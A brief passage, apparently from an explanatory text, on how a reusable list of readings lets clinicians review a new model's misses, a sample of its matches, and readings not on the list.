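The list of readings takes time to write, but researchers can reuse it. When a new model comes out, the clinicians need to review only its misses, a sample of its matches, and any reading not on the list.
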